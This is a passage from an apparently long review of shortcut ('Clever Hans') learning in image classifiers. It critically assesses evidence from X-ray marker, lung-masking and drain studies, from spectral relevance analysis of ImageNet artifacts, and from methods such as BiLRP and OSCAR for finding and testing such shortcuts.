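In a separate blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech published heatmaps for a network trained to diagnose disease from NIH chest X-rays. For each of the 49 regions, Zech computed the probability of disease based on that region, divided it by the disease's baseline rate, and took the logarithm. For pneumonia, with a baseline rate of 1.2%, a region with a probability of 5% gets $\ln(5/1.2) \approx 1.4$, and one with a probability of 0.6% gets about −0.7.

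For one patient with an enlarged heart, the attribution map was bright over the heart, as expected, but also over the word "PORTABLE" and the side marker. For another patient with an enlarged heart, who was X-rayed on a regular scanner, the area around the side marker counted against the diagnosis. Technicians use portable scanners for patients who are too sick to leave their beds, and many of these patients have advanced heart disease. The network seems to have adjusted its estimate based on the type of scanner.

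The pneumonia maps look worse. The network gave one X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, which put it in the top few percent of the dataset. The strongest evidence for pneumonia came from the lower edges of the image, while two of the most suspicious areas in the right lung counted against it. In another case, the network gave negative weight to the visible sign of disease in the upper right lung and positive weight to the word "PORTABLE" and the side markers.

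Knowing the type of scan can legitimately help a doctor. Bedside scans usually send the beam through the chest from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger than it is, so a careful doctor would want to see a larger apparent heart before diagnosing an enlarged one. In Zech's example, the word "PORTABLE" counted in favour of the diagnosis, which is the opposite of the correction a doctor would make.

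These maps are consistent with the network relying on the markers, and they come from the right kind of network. But they are a few hand-picked examples, and Zech did not erase or move a marker in any of them. If portable (bedside) scans look slightly different overall, the network might have given the same answer without the word on the marker. The NIH data don't record which scans were portable, so Zech could not count how often portable scans occurred with each disease. The post's wording is suitably careful ("appear", "suggest").

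### How the token became a sign of disease

Later writers have been less careful. Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, describe a network that gave an X-ray a "high disease probability" because of a metal L on the patient's left shoulder rather than any visible disease. They explain that technicians put the token directly on the body only when the patient is lying down because they are too weak to stand.

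Szandała and Maciejewski merge the hospital network's token heatmaps with the blog post's argument about portable scans, and present the result as established fact. Neither the paper nor the post says that technicians place the token on the body only when patients are lying down. Szandała and Maciejewski also credit the work to a different team, citing a paper about a heatmap method. They list Zech's preprint in their references but don't cite it at this point in the text.

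A milder version appears in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), which cites the 2018 study for the finding that models can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays. The 2018 study found that models can learn to exploit which hospital an X-ray came from, and that text and tokens help to reveal the hospital, but it did not test whether models use the text to detect pneumonia.

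### Swapping the markers

DeGrave and colleagues did run the missing experiment, but for COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained detectors for the disease on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, combining 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with the 112,120 older X-rays from NIH as negatives. Any feature that distinguished the sources, such as the style of the side markers, therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

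Heatmaps often highlighted the side markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. They then measured the change in the model's log odds, the logarithm of the predicted probability of COVID-19 divided by the predicted probability of its absence. The swap lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280, and raised the negative image's by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. An increase that large would take a probability of one in a million to roughly 50%.

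As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. For the negative image, they reported a p-value of 0.005, computed as $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $r$ is the number of random patches with a bigger effect and $n$ is 1,000. Four patches must therefore have raised the score more than the marker did. This control is rather strict, because a random patch from the other source can also carry traces of where it came from.

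The swap is direct evidence that a disease classifier can rely on side markers. Markers were both inserted and removed, with a proper control, and heatmaps had already highlighted them. But the figures are for one pair of images, and the training data made the shortcut about as strong as it could be. In the pneumonia data, knowing the hospital still left most of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. The swap makes it more plausible that the pneumonia networks used tokens, but doesn't show that they did.

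Shoulder position also affected the model's predictions. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, the log odds rose by 6.57. This increase, too, was larger than those from nearly all random patches. Erasing the side markers would not remove this shortcut, because it comes from patients' posture.

### Hiding the lungs, or everything else

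Classifiers can learn to label chest X-rays well above chance without seeing the lungs. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, trained five types of network to sort X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. They retrained each one on images with the lungs cut out along their outline, and again on images with rectangles over the lungs, which hid the outline too. ResNet-50, the best of the five, scored 93.3% on whole images, 92.7% without the lungs and 89.7% with the rectangles. The worst network scored 81.7% with the rectangles. Guessing would give about 33%, since the reported accuracies are averages over the three classes.

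With the lungs visible, Grad-CAM typically highlighted the lungs. After the researchers removed the lungs from the images and retrained the networks, it highlighted places such as the stomach and the arms. The first heatmaps may have been right about what the original networks used, but someone who saw only those maps would not have guessed that the rest of the image was almost as informative.

The COVID-19 images in this collection again came from different sources than the others, so it's not surprising that they could be identified from the surroundings. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, found a similar problem for ordinary pneumonia in three datasets that each came from a single institution. They became suspicious when heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs. With the lungs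 completely hidden, retrained networks still had AUCs of about 0.88, 0.79 and 0.74. The shape of the hidden area could have revealed the diagnosis, because pneumonia blurs the border of the lungs and makes them harder to outline. The researchers checked this on the first dataset by covering the lungs with rectangles instead, and the results barely changed.

They also ran the reverse test, starting with only the lungs visible and gradually uncovering the rest of the image. The network improved as more background appeared in the first two datasets but not in the third, even though the background was informative there too. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues conclude that the bias in the third dataset runs through the whole image rather than being located outside the lungs. It is also possible that the background repeated legitimate information, since sick patients may have a different posture, or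 tubes and wires on the chest.

These networks were all trained on masked images, so their results don't show what a network trained on whole X-rays uses. Sourget and colleagues tested networks trained on whole X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. The AUC was 0.86 on images with the lungs removed and 0.47, no better than guessing, on images showing only the lungs.

However, the AUC was 0.91 when the visible area was a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline. The rectangle adds the heart and the edges of the lungs, where the fluid collects, so a tight outline could easily cut off the disease itself. The low score may therefore be due more to the mask than to the network. The 0.86 is harder to explain this way, although fluid left outside the outline could contribute to it as well.

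None of these experiments shows whether markers and text are responsible. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, ran the reverse experiment, removing all markers and text at once. They first showed that COVID-19 networks were recognising the source of an image. They trained four networks on positive images from a mixed online collection and negative images from hospitals in Valencia, then tested them with the sources swapped. The networks found only 4% to 8% of the COVID-19 cases, whereas random guessing would have found half.

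The four networks did not need the markers to find COVID-19 cases, although their heatmaps often highlighted areas where text or symbols can appear. They had found an average of 83% of the cases in the collection's own test images, and they still found 83% after the researchers blacked out everything except the lungs and retrained them on the mixed collection. The retrained networks found only 57% of the cases in the Valencia images, so they had not switched to real signs of disease.

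Dhont and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from overall pixel values and not from text or symbols. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this, reporting telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a version of the same collection. But the conclusion is a little too strong, because retraining the networks with the text blacked out shows only that the shortcut doesn't require text. The original networks may still have used it. To find out, the researchers would have had to cover the text and test the original networks again.

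In this experiment, however, erasing the markers that the heatmaps highlighted would have left the classifiers just as dependent on the source, so it would not have repaired the dataset.

### Text that gives away the view

In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks depend on text, though for a task other than finding disease. They developed software that cleans up X-ray collections, in part by erasing the text burned into the images and filling the gaps with plausible background. To show that this is useful, they trained networks to recognise the view, meaning whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front.

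A network trained on the original X-rays became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images. Networks trained without text performed well whether or not the test images contained it, which shows that the edited images still held enough evidence to recognise the view. The first network must therefore have relied on the text or been disrupted by the editing.

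The researchers also measured how much the Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped with the text, dividing the area common to both by the total area covered by either. The overlap was smallest for the network trained on images with the text erased, which was consistent with the removal test.

Text on an X-ray often states the view, or says "PORTABLE", which nearly amounts to the same thing. A network trained to identify the view can therefore get the answer directly from the text, much as another network used the lead marker to tell left limbs from right ones. Selby and colleagues want their network to work on images without text, so they have good reason to prefer one that recognises the view from the anatomy. But a disease classifier would also have to link the view to the illness, so their result is not evidence that disease classifiers read the text.

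That step is plausible because sick patients more often get bedside scans, and DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can detect the view even in X-rays from new hospitals. A network could therefore use the text to detect the view and raise its estimate of disease. Decent evidence supports the separate steps, but none of these studies tested the whole chain by erasing "PORTABLE" from an X-ray and checking whether a pneumonia network's output falls.

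### Chest drains come from the treatment

A hospital's token stops being a useful cue at another hospital, but a chest drain remains one because doctors everywhere use drains to treat a pneumothorax. The drain then shows up in the X-rays they take to follow the patient's recovery. In the NIH test images used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, 63% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax (1,692 of 2,665) also showed a drain.

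According to *CLARiTy* (2025), Baltruschat and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps in 2019 to show that a network associated drains with pneumothorax. The main evidence, however, comes from comparing performance on images with and without drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a gap of 0.17 in AUC between the two.

The newer study found a much smaller gap. The researchers added a simple pneumothorax classifier to the image network from MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports. The AUC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This comparison can hide a shortcut, because the researchers also sorted the X-rays without a pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. Every image in the first group therefore shows a drain, whether or not the patient still has a pneumothorax. As with the ink around moles, the AUC can stay high even if drains raise every score.

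Another problem is that some of the drain labels are wrong. A program labelled which of the X-rays without a pneumothorax showed a drain, and when the authors checked five images themselves, they found drains in three that the program had labelled as having none. Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but such mistakes make the groups less distinct.

Zech and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that a network which detects drains might generalise well and still be of little use to doctors. Suppose that 60% of the pneumothorax images in a dataset show a drain, and that a network detects 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. Overall it detects 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. At a second hospital where the same share of images show a drain, it would again detect 77% and pass the external test. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, it would detect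 50%. X-rays taken before treatment would reveal this problem, even if they came from the hospital that supplied the training data.

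## Can a whole dataset be searched for shortcuts that nobody suspected?

Somebody found the copyright tag by looking closely at a single heatmap. Searching a whole dataset this way would require a person to open every heatmap, and they could easily miss a shortcut that affects one picture in fifty. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts all the heatmaps for a class into groups so that a person only has to look at a few from each. If a model uses the same corner in forty photographs that look different, the forty heatmaps will still resemble each other.

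### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

The procedure starts with an LRP heatmap for every image of one class. It divides each heatmap into a 20 × 20 grid and adds up the relevance in each cell, giving 400 numbers. (Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.) It then links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, the few heatmaps whose numbers differ least from its own. For a class with $n$ images, it uses about $\log n$ neighbours, or six for 400 images.

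The next step is to find out how many groups these links form. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. $W$ is the table of these values, and $D$ is a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their difference, $L = D - W$, is called the graph Laplacian. If $x$ assigns one number to each heatmap, then

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2.$$

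This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number, so $x$ must be constant within each connected group. We can choose the constant for each group independently, so the number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups.

Suppose three of five heatmaps are all linked to each other, and the other two form a pair. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real groups are rarely this separate. If one stray link joins the pair to the trio, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is zero, but the biggest jump, called an eigengap, still comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups. SpRAy uses a rescaled version of $L$ so that researchers can compare classes of different sizes.

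An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the heatmaps by similarity alone, with no information about what a horse is or what a copyright tag means. A person looks at examples from each group.

### Horses were the check, aeroplanes the discovery

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. In the other two, it was on the tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. These two groups are probably separate because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, and the tag falls in different cells in the two formats.

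When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, the tag did not produce a separate group. The deep network's heatmaps also formed a single large group, which fits the earlier finding that the network ignored the tag. But the researchers already knew about the tag, so the horse example shows only that SpRAy can find this kind of shortcut.

The clusters also led to a comparison across the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one, while the deep network's results hardly differed. This adds to the evidence from the few edited pictures. The same comparison was misleading for hurdles, where both models did better on pictures that had them. Horses in those pictures tend to face the camera in mid-jump, and the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees.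 That pose was probably easy for the network to recognise, though nobody erased the hurdles to check.

The discovery came from the deep network's heatmaps for aeroplanes. Several of the smallest eigenvalues had large gaps between them, and one small group of heatmaps was bright along the top and bottom edges of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and had not noticed this pattern.

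The bright strips were added when the photographs were prepared for the network. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers shrank each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the missing space by repeating the pixels at the border, and cut out the central 227 × 227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape picture shrinks to 256 × 192, so it gets 32 extra rows at the top and 32 at the bottom, and about 17 of each survive the crop. If the aeroplane is in the air, these rows are usually plain blue. Searching the original dataset for suspicious objects could not have revealed this cue.

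To test whether the network relied on the strips, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in five other ways. They mirrored the image at its edges, cropped it, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane pictures, noise the most and sky blue the least. For pictures of other things, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it.

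This is better evidence than the edited horse pictures because it covers the whole test set and includes both removal and insertion. It also has a useful control. Strips of random colour are just as artificial as sky-blue ones, but they lowered the score considerably more. The effect was larger for strips at the top and bottom (about 3,800 landscape pictures) than at the sides (about 900 portrait pictures), which makes sense if the network learned the cue from photographs of the sky.

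However, the network's heatmaps for aeroplanes had a very low outside-to-inside ratio, and Lapuschkin and colleagues say that it did not depend mainly on the border strips. It is also debatable whether padding is the cue, because the network may have learned to associate aeroplanes with plain sky, and the padding may have looked like more of it.

### Searching ImageNet

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so a person can look at the eigenvalues for each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training pictures each. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (2019), Anders, Marinč and colleagues adapted SpRAy to this scale and applied it to the convolutional network VGG16. They later expanded the work into *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

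They ranked the classes by a separability score, which is high when the groups of heatmaps are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. The score is an average over many possible numbers of groups, so nobody has to choose the number in advance. "Laptop" had the highest score at 4.77, compared with 1.28 for "stethoscope", and "sliding door" had the lowest at 0.41.

They also tried a new measure of how similar two heatmaps are. Comparing cell by cell treats the same shape in two places as two different things. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance instead compares the distances between points within each heatmap, so two bright spots ten pixels apart in one corner match two bright spots ten pixels apart in another, even if the pair has been rotated. This measure grouped the faces of great grey owls and the bright necks of ring-neck snakes, but most of its groups were hard to interpret.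 Anders and colleagues went back to the cell-by-cell distance, so the new measure did not produce the findings the work is known for.

Those findings include cues that nobody had planted for an experiment, such as a watermark in pictures of garbage trucks, a grey border around mountain bikes and strips above and below stethoscopes. Many pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) showed a wooden mannequin head, and others had digitally rounded corners. Someone had pasted identical puzzle patterns onto photographs in the "jigsaw puzzle" class. The expanded study also reported the Chinese watermark on cartons, and Li and colleagues later measured its effect.

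Anders and colleagues then tested some of the cues by adding them to pictures of other classes and by painting over them in pictures that had them. The changes in the average probability of the cue's own class, in percentage points, were:

| Class | Cue | Cue added to other classes | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern 1 | +1.6 | −1.5 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern 2 | +84.2 | −91.6 |
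| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern 3 | +95.4 | −93.1 |
| Stole | Mannequin head | +0.8 | −37.1 |
| Stole | Rounded corners | +0.04 | −17.6 |
| Mountain bike | Grey border | +0.01 | +2.1 |

They added each cue to 2,000 pictures, except the mannequin head, which they added to 10. The removal tests used between 10 and 44 pictures.

Two of the puzzle patterns have enormous effects both when added and when removed, but it is questionable whether they are shortcuts. A photograph with puzzle-piece outlines drawn over it looks like a jigsaw puzzle to a person too, and removing the outlines leaves an ordinary photograph. The patterns would be shortcuts only if the network learned a few particular templates instead of puzzles in general, and these tests don't distinguish between the two.

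The mannequin head is a more convincing shortcut, though the evidence comes from very few pictures. Removing the head greatly lowered the probability of "stole", while adding it to other pictures had almost no effect. A network could behave like this if it used the head as supporting evidence once it had detected something like a stole. But the researchers did not paint over a similar area elsewhere in the picture as a control, so the editing itself may account for part of the drop.

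The grey border is the most instructive case for judging heatmaps. LRP placed relevance on the border in a neat group of mountain-bike pictures, yet adding or removing it hardly changed the probability of "mountain bike". Anders and colleagues point out that other classes, such as "guillotine", also contain pictures with similar borders. That could explain why adding the border to other pictures hardly raised their probability of "mountain bike", but not why LRP highlighted a border that the network could do without.

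The researchers also found the puzzle patterns in ImageNet's validation pictures, so the usual accuracy checks could not have exposed them.

### Suppressing a cue as a further test

If a model relies on a cue, making it insensitive to that cue should change its behaviour. Anders and colleagues developed two ways to do this, which they call class artifact compensation.

One method adds the cue to training pictures of every class and trains the network further, so that the cue stops predicting any particular label. In a small trial with "garbage truck" and four other classes, one copy of the network trained on the original pictures and another on pictures that all had the watermark. On unaltered validation pictures, the first copy scored 98.2% and the second 99.8%. With the watermark on every validation picture, the first fell to 96.4% and the second stayed at 99.8%. The 1.6-point gap on unaltered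 pictures and the first copy's 1.8-point drop are in the expected direction, but each amounts to only four or five of the 250 validation pictures.

Repeating the experiment with 100 classes gave mixed results. Further training clearly helped with the Chinese watermark and the puzzle patterns, and slightly with the mannequin head. It made little or no difference for the rounded corners and the garbage-truck watermark, mainly because adding those cues had barely hurt the network. A watermark can apparently stand out in a heatmap without affecting accuracy much.

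The other method requires no further training. The researchers take the network's activations at some intermediate layer and train a linear classifier to tell pictures with the cue from pictures without it. The direction that best separates the two sets is called a concept activation vector. Let $a$ be a picture's activations, $v$ the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and $z$ the average activations of clean pictures. The method replaces $a$ with

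$$a' = a - (v^\top a)\,v + (v^\top z)\,v.$$

If a picture with a mannequin head has a value of 5 along $v$ and clean pictures average 1, the method changes the 5 to 1 and does not change anything at right angles to $v$.

Concept vectors can also be used to test how sensitive a model is to a concept. Anders and colleagues added the mannequin vector to the activations of pictures from 100 classes and rescaled the class scores so that the largest in each picture had size 1. At one layer, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Suppressing the vector brought the two scores back to 0.87 and 0.11.

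The recovery is less impressive than it looks, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge, because they removed the same vector that they had added. The experiment shows that the network associates the direction $v$ with stoles. To test whether $v$ stands for mannequin heads, they made more heatmaps, which is a weaker check than editing pictures.

Sometimes $v$ clearly represented more than the cue. The stole pictures with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no classifier could have learned from them which feature was the artifact. Suppressing the vector at a late layer mostly reduced the relevance of the stole and even increased that of the corners. In a network that sorted faces into male and female, a vector for shirt collars also represented uncovered ears. Suppressing it changed some predictions and lowered the overall accuracy, but these effects may not have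 been due to the collars.

In the skin-lesion data, the same method shifted relevance from the coloured patches to the mole. This result also depends on heatmaps, so Nauta's removal and insertion tests remain the better evidence that the patches were a shortcut.

### What a person still has to decide

A high separability score only means that some heatmaps form distinct groups. The "laptop" class scored high because it contains many near-identical computer-generated pictures of a laptop lid. The lid is part of a laptop, so a person has to decide whether recognising one particular rendering of it is a shortcut or just a consequence of duplicates in the data.

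Anders and colleagues divided the heatmaps for "swimming trunks" into 32 groups and ranked them by how much each contributed to the separability score. The top two groups contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which they considered a shortcut. A program that removed the top-ranked group would have removed valid pictures and kept the suspicious ones.

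The score for this class was also highest when Anders and colleagues clustered attributions at an intermediate layer instead of at the pixels. An upper body varies in position and pose, so its heatmaps don't line up as a border's do. They found that more complicated cues tended to separate best in deeper layers. A search that only uses pixel heatmaps could therefore miss these cues, but searching every layer gives people more groups to look through.

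To check the ranking, the researchers inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 chosen at random. High scores were a good sign of suspicious cues, but some classes near the bottom of the ranking had them too. The researchers used their own judgement to decide which classes had suspicious cues, and they describe that judgement as subjective.

An experiment with planted cues shows more clearly what SpRAy misses. For each of the ten digits in turn, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of that digit's handwritten pictures and trained a network. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured pictures from the others in six of the ten networks. Some of the remaining networks had barely learned to use the colour, so there was little to find. But the network for the digit 8 tended to label coloured digits as 8, and SpRAy did not reveal this. Finding no unusual groups is therefore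 weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts, even when the cue is as simple as a colour.

### Shortcuts in models that learn without labels

Developers now build many image classifiers on a model that someone else trained on a huge collection of pictures without task labels. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a small classifier learns to predict labels from those numbers. A flaw in the representation could affect every classifier that uses it.

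Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) describe *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* as the first study to show Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in models that flag unusual pictures. The earlier study compared heatmaps with people's markings of the real anomalies and found that every model it examined sometimes flagged a picture for the wrong reason.

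Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP to explain why a model treats two pictures as similar, since a representation has no class score for LRP to divide up. The similarity of pictures $x$ and $x'$ is the sum $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$, where $\Phi_k$ is the $k$-th number in the representation. BiLRP runs LRP on each $\Phi_k$ for both pictures and multiplies the results. If a patch of text has relevance 2 in one picture and another has relevance 3 in the other, the pair contributes 6 to the similarity. The result is a set of lines connecting the parts of the two pictures that make them similar.

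Researchers applied BiLRP to chest X-rays and to photographs of trucks and fish. In all three cases they found cues that they had not planted, but the follow-up tests provide much stronger evidence in some cases than in others.

The X-rays were the familiar mix of COVID-19 images from an online collection and older negatives from NIH. The model was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. BiLRP showed that it represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because of the text printed on them. A classifier using this representation reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly but labeled 10 of the 25 COVID-negative images from the online collection (40%) as positive.

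This pattern suggests that the classifier relied on some difference between the two sources. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to the text, but the false alarms alone can't show whether the classifier used the text, contrast, posture or another difference. Covering the text would have been a more direct test.

The truck result is better. BiLRP showed that CLIP used a logo in the lower left corner to match pictures of garbage trucks, so the researchers put the logo on every test picture. They did the same for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained only on images, and for an ordinary network trained with labels:

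| Model | Original truck pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The other models show that the logo didn't hide anything important. But CLIP might react to any added text, so a different logo would have been a useful control. When the researchers removed the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, and its accuracy on the original pictures didn't fall. So the drop came from CLIP's sensitivity to text, whether or not it had learned to associate this logo with garbage trucks.

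The small effect on the network trained with labels also agrees with the finding by Anders and colleagues that adding the garbage-truck watermark did little harm to their network.

In pictures of fish, BiLRP highlighted the people and not the fish. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR, 7.5 for Barlow Twins and 2.7 for CLIP. But it also fell by 2.0 points for the network trained with labels, so these pictures may simply be harder. Subtracting that leaves drops of 1.6, 5.5 and 0.7 points, and only the drop for Barlow Twins is large.

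Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise two crops of the same picture as a pair, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both crops. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so reading text is useful. These explanations are plausible, but comparing CLIP with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because CLIP also learned from different data.

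The last example concerns anomaly detectors that look for defects in factory products. A simple detector measures how far a picture is from its nearest neighbours among pictures of flawless products by adding up the squared differences over all the pixels. Faint noise across the whole picture can therefore affect the result more than a small defect does. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, and if each is off by just 0.02, the squared differences add up to about 60. A defect of 10 × 10 pixels that differs by 0.4 in every colour adds only 48.

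A heatmap of pixels shows where this noise is but not what kind of pattern it forms. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore also divided the score among frequencies, from broad gradients to fine grain, and found that much of the irrelevant contribution came from fine grain. They tested this by shrinking the pictures with a better method that smooths out the grain. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Blurring the detector's input prevented most of this increase.

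The detector relied on the grain, but the grain may not be a Clever Hans shortcut, since there is no evidence that it was more common in defective products. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, removing the grain lowered the score of every picture. More defects then fell below the old threshold, so a new threshold might recover part of the lost performance.

The experiments show that a classifier can inherit a weakness from the representation it is built on, but Kauffmann and colleagues built only one or two classifiers on each model, so we can't tell how many others would. The logo hurt CLIP's performance at sorting trucks, but the same weakness might do no harm in a task where no class tends to carry text.

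### Comparing three models instead of inspecting groups

SpRAy and BiLRP depend on a person recognising what the heatmaps highlight. This is difficult if the cue is something people can't see, such as the features that let a network identify a patient's sex from a brain scan. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced OSCAR, a statistical method for such cases.

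To test whether a disease-detection network relies on signs of the patient's sex, OSCAR compares it with two other networks. One predicts sex. The other, the balanced network, detects the disease but was trained on data in which sex and disease were roughly unrelated. For each network, OSCAR divides the heatmaps into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution in each image, and takes each region's median rank across all images. If the tested network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex network's even after accounting for what both rankings share with the balanced network's.

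The measure is a partial correlation. Let $r_{TS}$ be the correlation between the rankings of the suspect network and the sex network, and let $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ be their correlations with the balanced network's ranking. Then

$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{TS}$ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.5, $\rho$ is about 0.73, so most of the resemblance remains. If the other two are 0.9, $\rho$ is about −0.05. The resemblance then comes from all three networks favouring the same regions, perhaps because the lungs are there.

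Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. The features that reveal sex or gender are natural, but the researchers created their strong link to the label. For the X-rays, they selected 4,975 men without fluid and 4,975 women with it, but only 25 pictures each of men with fluid and women without it. Networks trained on such skewed data did much worse on their weakest group than networks trained on balanced data, at least for faces and X-rays. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across all three datasets and fell as the researchers added more of the rare combinations.

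They also checked whether a simple classifier could predict sex or gender from the networks' internal features. The classifier's AUC for faces was 0.982 with the most skewed data and 0.972 with balanced data, so it barely distinguished a network with a shortcut from one without. This is because a network can contain information about gender without using it to predict hair colour. OSCAR distinguished the networks much better.

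Still, a correlation between heatmaps doesn't measure reliance, because two networks can use the same region for different reasons. One might use the edge of the lungs to detect fluid, while the other uses it to detect breast tissue. The better evidence is that weakening the identified regions at test time reduced the differences in performance between groups.

OSCAR's test may also overstate the significance of correlations. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often a correlation as large as the real one appears, which treats the regions as interchangeable. But the default heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which produces a 7 × 7 grid for a standard ResNet-50. Enlarging that grid and dividing it into 14 × 14 regions gives 196 ranks based on only 49 values, so neighbouring regions will tend to have similar ranks whatever the network does.

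OSCAR doesn't require anyone to see the cue, but someone has to suspect the attribute behind it, such as sex, and have labels for that attribute before training the comparison networks. It could not have found the aeroplane padding unless someone had already thought to label the pictures by their borders.

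## Can cases found by attribution methods be used to test attribution methods?

Some researchers now use natural shortcuts, such as the copyright tag, to show that a new attribution method works. They treat the shortcut as after-the-fact ground truth. Nobody planted it, but people accept that a model relies on it, so a good heatmap of that model should highlight it.

The test is easy to run. Someone marks the cue's region in a set of pictures, computes heatmaps for a model that relies on the cue, and measures how much of the attribution falls inside the region. If $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ and $C$ is the marked region, a simple score is

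$$s = \frac{\sum_{p \in C} \max(R_p, 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(R_p, 0)},$$

the positive relevance inside the region divided by all the positive relevance. If the positive relevance adds up to 10 and the tag has 4 of it, $s$ is 0.4.

### What should the score be?

The correct value is known only if the model uses nothing but the cue. In the earlier example of a model that computes 0.2 × horse + 0.8 × tag, the correct share for the tag is 0.8. A method that gave the tag all the relevance would be wrong, but it would rank first if methods were ranked by how much relevance they gave the tag. If a model needs both the horse and the tag, removing either one eliminates the model's score, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

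Real models often use valid features alongside a shortcut. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) examined a network that relied partly on a watermark to recognise pictures of safes. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant filters that responded to the watermark, one after another, and found that these filters helped but were not decisive. The share of relevance that a heatmap should give the watermark is therefore presumably above 0 and below 1, which is too wide a range to grade a heatmap against.

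*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had the same problem with a spurious background and compared heatmaps with two different "correct" answers. The first gave all the relevance to the background, which assumes that the model used nothing else. The second weighted the first by the attribution for the background alone, so it depended partly on an attribution method.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, computed the share for natural cues in skin-lesion pictures, using LRP on the network VGG-16. They also pasted each cue into test pictures and measured the network's accuracy, which was 80.1% on the original pictures:

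| Cue | Share of relevance on the cue | Accuracy with the cue pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 45.5% | 71.5% |
| Ruler | 24.2% | 68.7% |
| Ink | 18.4% | 71.8% |

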